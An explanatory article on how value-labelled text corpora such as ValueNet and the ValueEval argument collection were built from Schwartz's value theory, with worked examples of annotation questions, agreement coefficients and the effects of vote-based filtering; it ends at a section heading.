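# Datasets that label everyday texts with human values: how they were built and what models learn from them

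## What it means to label a text with a value

A value-labelled corpus is a collection of short texts, each tagged with one or more human values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The texts may be everyday scenarios ("telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings"), arguments from public debates, social media posts or sentences from party manifestos. Annotators, most of them paid by the task, supply or check the labels. Researchers then use the corpus to train a value detector, a model that predicts which values a text involves, or to test how well an existing language model predicts them.

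Teams have built these datasets for different reasons. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *VALUENET*, wanted chatbots that pick up on what a user cares about. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, started from the observation that people with the same information still disagree about what to do. Both teams took most of their label names from one psychological theory, as did most later teams. A label such as "benevolence" therefore looks the same across datasets, but its meaning varies because the teams asked their annotators different questions.

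### Values as psychologists define them

Psychologists use the word "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean almost anything a person approves of. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* lists five features of values: they are beliefs tied to emotion; they refer to desirable goals; they extend beyond any specific action or situation; people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events; and each person ranks them against one another.

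The third feature, that values apply across situations, separates them from norms and attitudes. "Do not read a colleague's mail" is a norm about one kind of act, while honesty applies at work, at home and on a tax return. Kiesel and colleagues quote Schwartz's test cases, in which security and independence count as values but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

How people rank values matters just as much. Nearly everyone thinks success and kindness are both worth having, but people differ over which they would put first when the two conflict. Psychologists call a person's ranking their value priorities. A label on a text doesn't record this ranking. The label "achievement" on a sentence indicates that success is at stake, but not how much the author, the annotator or anyone else would give up for it.

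According to Schwartz (2022), people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. People also rarely name their values when they write. This makes annotation hard, because annotators have to infer the values from the text, and different annotators may infer different ones.

### Schwartz's circle and its versions

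Most of these corpora are based on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because interaction and group life run smoothly only if people restrain impulses that might hurt others.

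Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more pursuing one tends to interfere with pursuing the other. Seeking personal success (achievement) is compatible with seeking authority over others (power) but conflicts with looking after people who need help (benevolence). Seeking novelty (stimulation) conflicts with keeping old customs (tradition). Two dimensions summarise the pattern: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. The four ends of these dimensions are the higher-order groups.

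The table follows the circle round from self-direction to universalism, which borders on self-direction again.

| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group | Categories in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
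| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
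| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the original circle, with tradition on the outside, because both involve giving way to the expectations of others. For conformity, those expectations come from parents, teachers and bosses, and for tradition, they come from religion and custom.

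In his overview, Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from samples in 67 nations. The boundaries between the ten values are less well founded. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the values form a continuum of motives and that his partition of it was "arbitrary", and he later compared the circle to the continuum of colours. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues therefore divided the circle into 19 narrower values. They split broad values where both the definition and earlier data pointed to separate parts. They also added face, which means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and humility, both of which the old definitions had blurred. They then tested the 19 values with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The 19 were statistically distinguishable, and their order round the circle largely matched the prediction. A few placements remained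 doubtful, including that of universalism-nature.

A corpus with a single "security" label cannot separate concern for societal security from concern for personal security, and the difference can matter a good deal. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of people who expected immigration to have bad consequences. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted that view, but concern for personal security did not predict it at all.

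Because the values form a continuum, annotators will sometimes hesitate between neighboring ones. A text about obeying one's grandmother at a religious feast lies near the border of conformity and tradition, and an annotator who hesitates there has probably understood both definitions. The circle also describes people's motives, and texts don't have to follow it. An argument can easily appeal to two opposed values, even though Schwartz argues that one act can hardly serve both at once. Kiesel and colleagues found that most of their arguments involved both values with a personal focus and values with a social focus.

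### The steps of building a corpus

Whatever the texts and the theory, the work runs through much the same steps.

1. Choose the texts. Qiu and colleagues searched an existing collection of social situations for words associated with each value. The team behind *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of social media, instead took posts representative of real users' feeds. A keyword search finds plenty of material for each value, but it favours texts that come close to naming the value. A sample of feeds is truer to what people read, and is likely to hold few examples of the rarer values.
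2. Choose the value list. It can have ten entries, 19, or some other number. Qiu and colleagues kept the ten for simplicity and filed hedonism under self-enhancement alone, where Schwartz has it straddle two groups. Kiesel and colleagues went finer and asked about 54 specific values, such as "be polite".
3. Write the annotation question, the exact question that an annotator answers about each text, and decide which answers to allow.
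4. Recruit annotators and screen them. Both teams hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Qiu and colleagues hid test questions with known answers among the real ones; Kiesel and colleagues gave each worker a few trial tasks and checked the results by hand.
5. Aggregate the answers into one label per text. The simplest rule is a vote. Kiesel and colleagues used MACE, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and the most probable label together, so that a careless worker counts for less.
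6. Filter. A team may drop the texts on which annotators split, as Qiu and colleagues did with every scenario on which fewer than three of four workers agreed. The labels that remain are cleaner, and the texts that remain are easier than the ones the team started with.
7. Release the data, usually with a fixed division into a part for training models and a part for testing them. If the release holds only the aggregated labels, nobody outside the team can recompute the agreement or try another voting rule.

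Of these choices the annotation question does most to fix what a label means.

### One scenario, three questions

Take the scenario "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" and the value benevolence.

An annotator can judge whether the event promotes or harms the value. Qiu and colleagues showed workers the definition of a value, asked how a scenario affects it, and coded the answers "yes", "no" and "unrelated" as +1, −1 and 0. Such a label has a valence, meaning it records whether the value counts for or against the act. Many people would say that the lie promotes benevolence, since it spares the friend some pain. The opposite answer is also defensible, because one of Schwartz's older questionnaires measures benevolence partly by how much a person cares about being honest.

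An annotator can also judge somebody's reasoning. Suppose a man defends the lie by saying "polite people don't embarrass each other". Kiesel and colleagues ask their annotators to imagine asking the speaker "Why is that good?" and to decide whether he might answer that it is good to have the value in question. "Because it is good to be polite" fits him well, and politeness belongs to conformity. "Because it is good to be loving", which would point to benevolence, fits rather badly. The label for benevolence therefore moves towards "no", although the lie and its effect on the friend have not changed.

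A woman might argue against the same lie by saying, "She will find out, and then she won't believe a word you say." Her argument could naturally be justified by honesty, which Kiesel and colleagues classify under benevolence. An annotator would therefore label her argument "yes" for benevolence, even though another annotator, asked about the lie's effects, could well have scored the lie itself +1 for benevolence. Neither annotator would be mistaken, but a model trained on a mixture of the two kinds of label would receive contradictory information about the same lie.

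The remaining option is to ask whether the text expresses the value, as *Whose Values?* did with social media posts. The label then depends largely on what counts as expressing a value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives a strict definition in its instructions to the language model that rates the texts. A text reflects a value if it supports the value, and the mere appearance of the value's name must never raise the score. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of political texts, includes a looser guideline, which applies the label "security: societal" when a sentence "concerns safety, order or stability for society". A sentence that sets out the responsibilities of a national defence force therefore gets the label, even though it makes no argument.

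The bare scenario about the lie falls between the two. Under a looser rule, it would easily qualify for the benevolence label because it concerns a friend's welfare. But it describes the lie without recommending it, so a reader looking for support for the value could reasonably give it a low rating.

The label also depends on which answers annotators are allowed to give. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators read short texts in Russian and had to pick the single most prominent of Schwartz's ten values for each. Under that format, the lie would probably be labeled "benevolence", and the conformity in it would go unrecorded even if the annotator clearly saw it. A separate yes-or-no question for each value could record both.

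Annotators can answer all of these questions without saying what they themselves value. Someone who thinks every lie is wrong can still report that this one spares the friend's feelings, or that the man who defends it cares about politeness. The questionnaire of Schwartz and colleagues, by contrast, measures the respondent's own priorities. Respondents read short portraits of people with particular goals and rate how similar each one is to themselves, on a scale that in one version runs from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The rating instruction in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses almost the same six steps but replaces "me" with "this concept", so the rating describes a text instead of a person.

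Descriptions of the corpora do not always distinguish between judging how a text relates to a value and personally holding that value. Qiu and colleagues call their labels the annotator's "attitude" seen through a value, which sounds like personal approval. They explain the scores more carefully, saying that people who appreciate a given value would find the higher-scoring actions more desirable. An annotator can accept that conditional statement without appreciating the value. An annotator's own outlook may still affect how they read a text, and *Whose Values?* starts from the fact that different people label the same post with different values. But any such effect is an influence on the annotator's answer, since annotators were not asked to report their own outlook.

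### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Whichever question a team chooses, it will want to know whether annotators answer it alike. The simplest measure, the share of texts on which two annotators agree, is misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Chance agreement is higher when there are fewer possible answers: two annotators who choose at random will match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. It is also higher when one answer is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case with two categories, one of which contains 95% of the items. Annotators who answered at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Value labels are often lopsided in this way because most values are absent from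 most texts.

Agreement coefficients correct for luck. The two that matter most for these corpora, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, share one formula when every disagreement counts as equally serious:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the annotators' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number.

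With more than two annotators, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a text, averaged over all texts. For example, four annotators form six pairs. If three of them say "yes" and one says "no", three of the six pairs agree, and the text scores 0.5.

Calculating chance agreement requires a model of random answering. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* presents Fleiss's version of kappa, designed for data in which each item has the same number of raters but not necessarily the same people, as is normal in crowd work. The method pools everyone's answers, squares each answer's share of the pool and adds up the squares. The result is the probability that two independent draws from the pool match. Alpha uses the same pool but draws the second answer without putting the first one back, which corrects for small samples. With many texts, the difference nearly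 disappears.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) illustrates both with a small example in which two annotators, Meg and Owen, label each of ten items 1 or 0. Here 1 can stand for "this text involves benevolence" and 0 for "it does not".

| | Owen answers 1 | Owen answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg answers 1 | 1 text | 1 text |
| Meg answers 0 | 3 texts | 5 texts |

The two annotators agree on the one text that both marked 1 and on the five that both marked 0, so observed agreement is 6/10 = 0.6. Their 20 pooled answers include 14 zeros and 6 ones.

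For Fleiss' kappa, chance agreement is (14/20)² + (6/20)² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05.

For alpha, the chance of drawing two zeros is (14 × 13) / (20 × 19), and the chance of drawing two ones is (6 × 5) / (20 × 19). They sum to 212/380, or about 0.558. Alpha is then (0.6 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or about 0.095, which is the figure Krippendorff gives.

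Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the texts, which is barely better than two people would do by guessing. The agreement expected from guessing depends heavily on the number of options. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two annotators picked the same one of ten values for 62.4% of the texts, hardly more than Meg and Owen's 60%. The annotators' kappa was 0.58, because guessing among ten values would have produced agreement on only about a tenth of the texts.

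Alpha is also useful for value labels because it allows for missing answers, so annotators need not all have seen the same texts, and because it can count some disagreements more heavily than others. In its general form, alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the researcher decides how much each kind of mismatch adds to both. On a six-point scale, a 5 against a 6 can then count for far less than a 1 against a 6. However, the same answers give different alphas under different weightings, and Artstein and Poesio warn that this makes alpha harder to interpret.

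They also warn that good agreement doesn't ensure correct labels, since two observers may share the same prejudice and both be wrong. If every annotator mistakes a question about effects for one about approval, they may agree very well, but their labels will record approval instead of effects.

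## ValueNet and its four-vote filter

ValueNet contains 21,374 short scenarios from daily life, each labeled for how it bears on one of Schwartz's ten values. Qiu and colleagues published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2022 and believed it was the first large text dataset about human values. They used a model trained on the labels to reward chatbots for replies that suit a given persona. For every label in the main release, at least three of four paid workers gave the same answer.

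Qiu and colleagues took their scenarios from an earlier collection of everyday situations, which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Social Chemistry 101* to study social norms.

### The situations and rules of Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues gathered about 104,000 situations, each a single sentence or title, from four places.

| Source | Situations | What the team took | Example |
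|---|---|---|---|
| r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | Post titles, without the opening "AITA for" | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions | 32,000 | Post titles | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| ROCStories, a corpus of everyday stories | 30,000 | Single sentences likely to mention two people | "When he got to the assembled class he became very nervous." |
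| Dear Abby, an American advice column | 12,000 | Headlines | "Man With Breast Cancer Experiences Extra Stress" |

The two Reddit forums supply about 60% of the situations. People tend to post there when they feel guilty or have quarrelled with someone, so the collection contains more bad behaviour than everyday life does. The titles also leave out most of the story. A reader of the Spotify title can't tell whether the ex was paying for the account, which could well decide whether the ban was fair. Other r/AmItheAsshole users read the full post and vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues did not use those votes.

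The project hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write rules of thumb instead. Each worker saw a situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to judge an action and make sense without the situation. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". The project produced 292,000 rules. Workers then labelled the rules with twelve attributes, including how many people would probably agree and how much cultural pressure people feel about the action.

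Before joining the main group, these workers took a paid qualification with a quiz on the guidelines, then moved to a small trial pool where the team read every rule they wrote. The 137 people who got through were 55% women and 89% white, and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. On 400 rules, each labelled by 50 workers, Forbes and colleagues found that women and city dwellers tended to expect slightly wider agreement with a judgment than others did. The public files hold no annotator demographics, so outsiders could not easily repeat that analysis. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' gender, age and income.

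Qiu and colleagues seem to have used the situations without the rules. The scenarios they print, such as "I miss mom" and "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed", lack the verdict that every rule must contain. ValueNet's workers therefore had to work out for themselves how a situation related to a value such as conformity, which a rule like "it is rude to run a blender at 5am" would mostly have told them. These workers were a separate group from the 137 rule writers, whose opinions did not enter ValueNet.

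### Finding scenarios by keyword

To find scenarios for each value, Qiu and colleagues searched the collection with three sets of keywords. The first set came from Schwartz's own definitions, which for benevolence include "helpful", "honest", "forgiving" and "loyal". The second came from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and included words with a similar meaning, words that often describe the originals, and words that the originals tend to call to mind. The third contained the original words' near neighbours in GloVe, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. People then checked the lists, and the search ignored word endings, so that "helps" would match "help".

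ValueNet's 21,374 scenarios cover at most about a fifth of Social Chemistry's 104,000 situations. Some of the situations left out involve no value worth labelling, but the search also misses some that plainly do.

A small test by hand shows how a keyword search can miss relevant situations and match others by accident. Forbes and colleagues print twenty situations drawn at random, five from each source. If the search uses only Schwartz's own words, splits phrases such as "family security" into single words, and ignores endings, six of the twenty contain a match. The fourteen without one include "My girlfriend cheated and im cheating back on her", "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend" and "I hate myself because I couldn't save my mother", all of which concern how people treat those close to them. Matches can also be accidental. A woman who wears slippers to protect her feet from a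 child's toys would turn up under universalism, because Schwartz lists "protecting the environment" there. A post by someone who pretends to hate pickles so that a partner can have them would correctly turn up under benevolence, but only because it says the partner "LOVES pickles".

The full lists are longer than Schwartz's and would no doubt recover some of the missed scenarios, since "cheating" is an obvious associate of "honest". The people who checked the lists may also have prevented some false matches by removing words like "protect". Workers can correct any remaining false matches by answering "unrelated", but they never see the scenarios that the search misses.

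The search also affects what "unrelated" means in ValueNet. Nearly all the scenarios with that label contain a word that someone associated with the value, but workers judged that the value was not at stake. The label therefore rarely applies to text that has nothing to do with the value and uses none of its vocabulary.

Some outside evidence suggests that value words tell a reader little within this dataset. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple program that predicts a value whenever a text contains a word from a published value dictionary. The program was scored by macro F1, the average over categories of the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). It scored 0.45 on ValueNet, where predicting every value for every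 text scored 0.40. On the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected, it scored 0.64 against 0.11. The small gain on ValueNet would be expected if its related and unrelated scenarios both contain value words. But the two sets of texts also differ in other ways, and people who argue in public may name their values more often than people who write confessions.

Each scenario is labeled for a particular value, apparently the one whose keywords it matched. For example, a scenario found by searching for "honest" has a label for benevolence but may not have one for conformity or security. Anyone who trains a model on ValueNet and marks the missing values as "unrelated" is adding labels that no worker gave.

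### What the workers judged

In the paper's text, Qiu and colleagues say they asked workers "how the provided scenarios will affect one's value". They expected workers to answer "yes" (+1) if an event promotes or protects the goals behind a value, "no" (−1) if it hinders or threatens them, and "unrelated" (0) otherwise.

The label therefore records the direction of an effect but not its size. Forgetting a friend's birthday and abandoning a friend in hospital can both score −1 on benevolence. The label also does not record whether the act was right overall, since an act can harm one value for the sake of another.

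Some of the wording is easy to misread. In ordinary speech, "no" can mean that an act harms a value or that it does nothing for it, but only the first meaning fits the code −1. "One's value" could be the value defined on the screen or the worker's own. Many of the source texts also describe a feeling or a piece of news instead of an act. A worker labeling "Best friend just got engaged" for benevolence must first decide whether the question is about the engagement, the friendship or the person posting.

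The team interprets the scores in more than one way. The ValueNet paper treats "I miss mom" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, which is a claim about a person's priorities. *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper about characters in a fantasy text game, treats a higher score on security as meaning that people prefer the action as far as security goes. The second interpretation is closer to the original question, but neither quite matches what the workers were judging.

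To make sure that workers understood the task, Qiu and colleagues kept the definition of the value on the screen throughout and began each assignment with three worked examples, one for each possible answer. Workers then had to answer one question correctly before going on to ten more, two of which were hidden checks. The checks came from 100 scenarios that two PhD students had labelled in advance and agreed on.

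Of the 681 experienced workers who took part, 443 (65%) passed. The paper doesn't give the pass mark. Someone guessing would get two three-way checks right one time in nine, so the checks should have caught most people clicking at random, especially over several assignments. The checks also favoured workers who read the question as the two students did, so if the students had an odd reading of "unrelated", the screening would have spread it through the pool. To build a large pool of qualified workers, the team ran the selection on the values with the most scenarios.

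Four votes on each of 21,374 scenarios come to 85,496 answers. If only the 443 qualified workers' answers counted, each worker gave an average of 193, not counting answers on scenarios that the team later dropped. Qiu and colleagues' project page mentions three rounds of work on Mechanical Turk. The paper doesn't report how evenly the answers were spread among workers, and on crowd platforms a few people often do much of the labelling.

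### What the filter keeps

Before any filtering, Qiu and colleagues measured 64.9% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48, so workers agreed far more often than they would have by guessing but still disagreed a good deal. With three possible answers, chance agreement in Fleiss' formula is at least one third, so 64.9% agreement between pairs of workers allows a kappa of at most 0.47. The small discrepancy with the reported 0.48 could come from averaging one of the figures over the ten values.

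It is worth working out what the rule of three matching votes does, because it sounds stricter than it is.

Suppose first that all four workers guess at random among the three answers. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible outcomes. All four workers agree in 3 of them. Exactly three agree in another 24, because there are three choices for the shared answer, four for the worker who disagrees and two for that worker's answer. So 27 of the 81 outcomes pass the filter, which means one third of the scenarios would survive even if nobody had read them.

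Now suppose that each worker is right 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong answers. The chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 0.8192.

For one particular wrong answer, the chance of three or more votes is

0.1⁴ + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0037,

and there are two wrong answers, which makes 0.0074. About 82% of scenarios pass with the right label, under 1% pass with a wrong one, and the team throws away the remaining 17%. A single worker would have mislabelled one scenario in five. Among the scenarios that survive the vote, fewer than one in a hundred is wrong.

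An accuracy of 80% is a reasonable figure to try, because two workers who are each right that often would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of scenarios, close to what Qiu and colleagues reported. If workers' mistakes were independent, very few of ValueNet's labels would be wrong.

However, workers' mistakes often aren't independent, and voting makes a shared mistake look more reliable than it did before. Suppose the careful answer for benevolence in the scenario "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" is "yes", but 60% of workers think the question is whether lying is acceptable and answer "no". "No" then gets at least three of the four votes 48% of the time, while "yes" does so only 18% of the time.

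The remaining case is a scenario on which careful people differ. If half of all qualified workers would say "yes" and half "no", four of them will split evenly only 6 times in 16. The other 10 times, at least three will give the same answer and the scenario will stay in the dataset.

| How workers answer | Scenarios kept | Labels on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the three answers | 33% | One third right |
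| Right 80% of the time, with independent and evenly spread mistakes | 83% | 99% right |
| 60% share one misreading, 40% read the question carefully | 65% | 27% right |
| Evenly divided between "yes" and "no" | 63% | Half "yes", half "no" |

Qiu and colleagues explain the filter as a way to keep the dataset to attitudes that people commonly share. It does remove contested scenarios, but only about three in eight of those on which workers are evenly divided. The rest stay in the data with a label that depends on which four workers happened to vote, and four votes are too few to distinguish a scenario like this labeled −1 from one that everybody would label −1. The test set went through the same filter, so we can learn little from a test score about how a model does on the scenarios that were removed.

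### How many scenarios there were to begin with

The ValueNet paper doesn't report how many scenarios workers labelled before the filter was applied. It gives 21,374 as both the number of scenarios curated from Social Chemistry and the number in the final dataset. The count before filtering would make it much easier to judge how clean the labels are.

If the 64.9% agreement figure is the share of matching pairs of votes, averaged over scenarios, the workers could have labelled anywhere from 21,374 to about 45,000 scenarios. A unanimous scenario contributes 1 to the average, a three-to-one vote 1/2, a two-two split 1/3, and a split over all three answers 1/6. The smallest share of scenarios that could have passed the filter is 47%, with all of those unanimous and the rest split two-two, which gives the upper figure. The lower figure assumes that every scenario passed, with 30% unanimous and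 70% at three to one.

Within that range, very different conditions can produce the same average agreement. In the example above, where every worker is right 80% of the time on every scenario, 83% of scenarios pass, so the team must have started with about 26,000. Suppose instead that 47% of the scenarios are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 53% are so unclear that workers effectively guess. Average agreement is again 64.9%, but only 65% of scenarios pass, so the team must have started with about 33,000. A third of the guessed scenarios pass, and two thirds of those have the wrong answer, so 18% of the surviving labels are wrong.

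Neither story is likely to be exactly true. Workers who passed the screening wouldn't have to guess on half the material, and scenarios are certainly not all equally hard. But the published agreement figures are consistent with both stories, even though one implies an error rate under 1% and the other a rate near one in five. The number of scenarios before filtering and the share of unanimous votes among those that passed would each provide some evidence about which is closer to the truth.

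### The balanced and augmented versions

Qiu and colleagues released ValueNet in three versions because the original is unbalanced across its ten values. Benevolence has the most examples, as one might expect in a collection about friends, partners and relatives.

The "balanced" version has fewer benevolence scenarios because it drops some of those labeled "no" and "unrelated". The remaining labels are unchanged, but "yes" scenarios make up a larger share because all of them are kept, and a model trained on this version gets fewer examples of people letting each other down. The team reports that the smaller sample made its model less accurate on benevolence.

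To get more neutral examples, the "augmented" version adds scenarios on which the workers agreed less and labels them "unrelated". This records disagreement about a value as if the value were not involved.

The new label can fit badly. A scenario with three or more votes for "unrelated" would have passed the filter, so at least two of the four workers must have said that each recoded scenario promoted or harmed the value. In the clearest case, two workers say that the lie to the friend promotes benevolence and two say that it harms it. All four think benevolence is involved, but the augmented version labels the scenario "unrelated".

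The augmented labels would cause the most trouble for a researcher who wants to know only whether a value is relevant. Van der Meer and colleagues reused ValueNet in this way, merging +1 and −1 into a single "relevant" class and taking 0 to mean that the value plays no apparent role. That reading is sensible for the original labels, where a 0 means that at least three workers chose "unrelated". Applied to the augmented labels, it would class some of the most contested scenarios in the collection as "not relevant". Qiu and colleagues found that the extra data made their own models better at predicting "unrelated" and worse at predicting the other two answers, which is roughly what one would expect if many of the new neutral scenarios resemble the "yes" and "no" ones.

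The recoded scenarios could still be useful as a sample of hard cases. If the team put every rejected scenario into the augmented version, readers could work out from its size how many scenarios the workers originally labelled.

### English-speaking North America

Qiu and colleagues say that the dataset concerns English-speaking cultures in North America, and that one-sentence descriptions leave out context such as culture. Forbes and colleagues had stated the same cultural limit for Social Chemistry, so it applies to the choice of situations as well as to the labels. Unlike Forbes and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues report only how many workers they had, so readers can't check how much of North America the workers represent.

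ValueNet links its search for commonly agreed attitudes to the fact that Schwartz's values rest on surveys in 82 countries. The link is weaker than it looks, because the surveys concern the values people hold and don't show that people in those cultures would agree on how a given event affects a value. Forbes and colleagues mention kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting. People in two countries may care equally about politeness, which belongs to conformity, but one group may expect the kiss while the other is embarrassed by it. The right label for conformity would then be +1 in one country and −1 in the other. Four workers from the same country would probably agree, so the scenario would pass the filter with no sign that the label might be reversed elsewhere.

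## The ValueEval argument collection and its 54 yes/no questions

Three paid workers judged every text in the ValueEval collection against 54 values, answering one yes-or-no question per value. A "no" in these data is therefore based on workers' answers. ValueNet's workers judged each scenario against only one value, so most pairs of scenario and value in that dataset have no answer.

Each text is an argument with a conclusion ("We should adopt an austerity regime"), a premise, and a stance that records whether the premise speaks for or against the conclusion. Kiesel and colleagues released the first 5,270 arguments as *Webis-ArgValues-22* (2022). Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues extended the collection to 9,324 for a public competition and described it in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024). The competition drew 39 teams (*SemEval-2023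 Task 4*, 2023).

### From four questionnaires to 54 values

Kiesel and colleagues built their list of 54 values from four questionnaires that social scientists already used. They started with the 2012 version of Schwartz's value survey, which supplied 45 of the values. They then compared it with three other lists, using a sample of arguments to find missing values. The Rokeach Value Survey (1973) has 36 values, divided into desirable ends and desirable ways of behaving. The Life Values Inventory (2002) comes from counselling and therapy. The World Values Survey has recorded people's priorities since 1981, and its data cover 51 territories.

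Based on the comparison, the team added nine values: have privacy, be intellectual, be courageous, have a comfortable life, be behaving properly, have the own family secured, be loving, be logical, and have an objective view. The first seven fit into Schwartz's 19 categories. The last two did not follow from the human needs on which he based those categories, so the team created a twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", and placed it on the circle between tolerance and self-directed thought.

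Four of the nine added values each apply to more than a tenth of the arguments in the extended collection. One of them, "have a comfortable life", applies to 18%, making it the third most common value. "Be logical" is harder to judge, since anyone who gives reasons for a view presumably thinks it good to be logical. Workers could have said "yes" to it for almost every argument, but the final labels include it for only 11.5%.

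As a further check, the team invited workers to name values they thought were missing. The workers made 48 suggestions, such as "be humane", "be fair" and "be modern". The team decided that existing values, alone or in combination, covered most of them.

Every value's name begins with "be" or "have", after Rokeach's distinction between behaviour and ends, so that it fits into a sentence like "it is good to be creative". Forty-one of the values match an item in the World Values Survey, so a researcher could compare the values people draw on in arguments with the ones they tell interviewers they care about.

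Workers answered questions only about the 54 values. An argument is assigned one of the 20 categories if it has any value in that category, so larger categories can accumulate more false labels. Hedonism contains one value ("have pleasure"), while achievement, "security: personal" and "benevolence: caring" contain five each. Suppose that each value is wrongly attached to 2% of the arguments that lack it, independently of the others. Hedonism would then be wrongly assigned to 2% of the arguments that don't involve it, and a category of five values to 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

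The competition used only the categories, and later projects have often done the same. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), a study of Dutch citizens' comments on energy policy, annotators used the 54 values, and the researchers grouped the answers into 20 categories to keep the analysis manageable.

### Where the arguments come from

| Source | What it is | 2022 collection | Extended collection |
|---|---|---|---|
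| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | Arguments that crowd workers wrote on 71 controversial topics | 5,020 (95.3%) | 7,368 (79.0%) |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | Proposals and comments on an EU consultation platform | – | 1,098 (11.8%) |
| Group Discussion Ideas | An Indian website with pros and cons on topics in the news | 100 (1.9%) | 399 (4.3%) |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | – | 279 (3.0%) |
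| Zhihu | A Chinese question-answering website | 100 (1.9%) | 100 (1.1%) |
| The New York Times | Editorials on the pandemic | – | 80 (0.9%) |
| African Arguments | Editorials on a pan-African news platform | 50 (0.9%) | – |
| Total | | 5,270 | 9,324 |

Four fifths of the arguments in the extended collection still come from the IBM source, for which paid workers each wrote one argument for and one against a topic that somebody else had chosen. Other workers then rated whether a person preparing a speech would be likely to use each argument as it stood, and the ValueEval team kept those that at least half of the raters approved. The premises are about 20 words long, and each topic has just over a hundred arguments on average.

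Because the collection has many arguments on few topics, how often a value appears in a source depends heavily on which topics that source covers. "Have good health" applies to 27.5% of the New York Times arguments because the team picked editorials tagged with the coronavirus, vaccination or epidemics. "Be protecting the environment" applies to 15.6% of the Future of Europe arguments and 3.6% of the IBM ones.

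The smaller sources needed more editing. For the African editorials, the team usually had to piece together a conclusion from several sentences. The arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha were translated from Arabic into Farsi and then into English. The team took 181 premises from the book word for word and distilled another 121, worked out the conclusions themselves, and reworded a few premises so that they opposed the conclusion. They then left out 23 unclear arguments. Workers judged what the speaker of such an argument might say in defence of its premise, but the researchers had partly created that speaker. Kiesel and colleagues say they don't regard any part of the collection as representative of its culture, and that they included the non-US parts mainly to test how well a model handles unfamiliar material.

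The extended collection includes 4,569 of the 5,270 arguments in the first one. To keep similar arguments from appearing in both the training and test data, the team put all arguments with the same conclusion on the same side of the split. They therefore dropped 651 of the original IBM arguments, whose conclusions appear in the new test set. The African editorials are also missing.

### One argument, 54 questions

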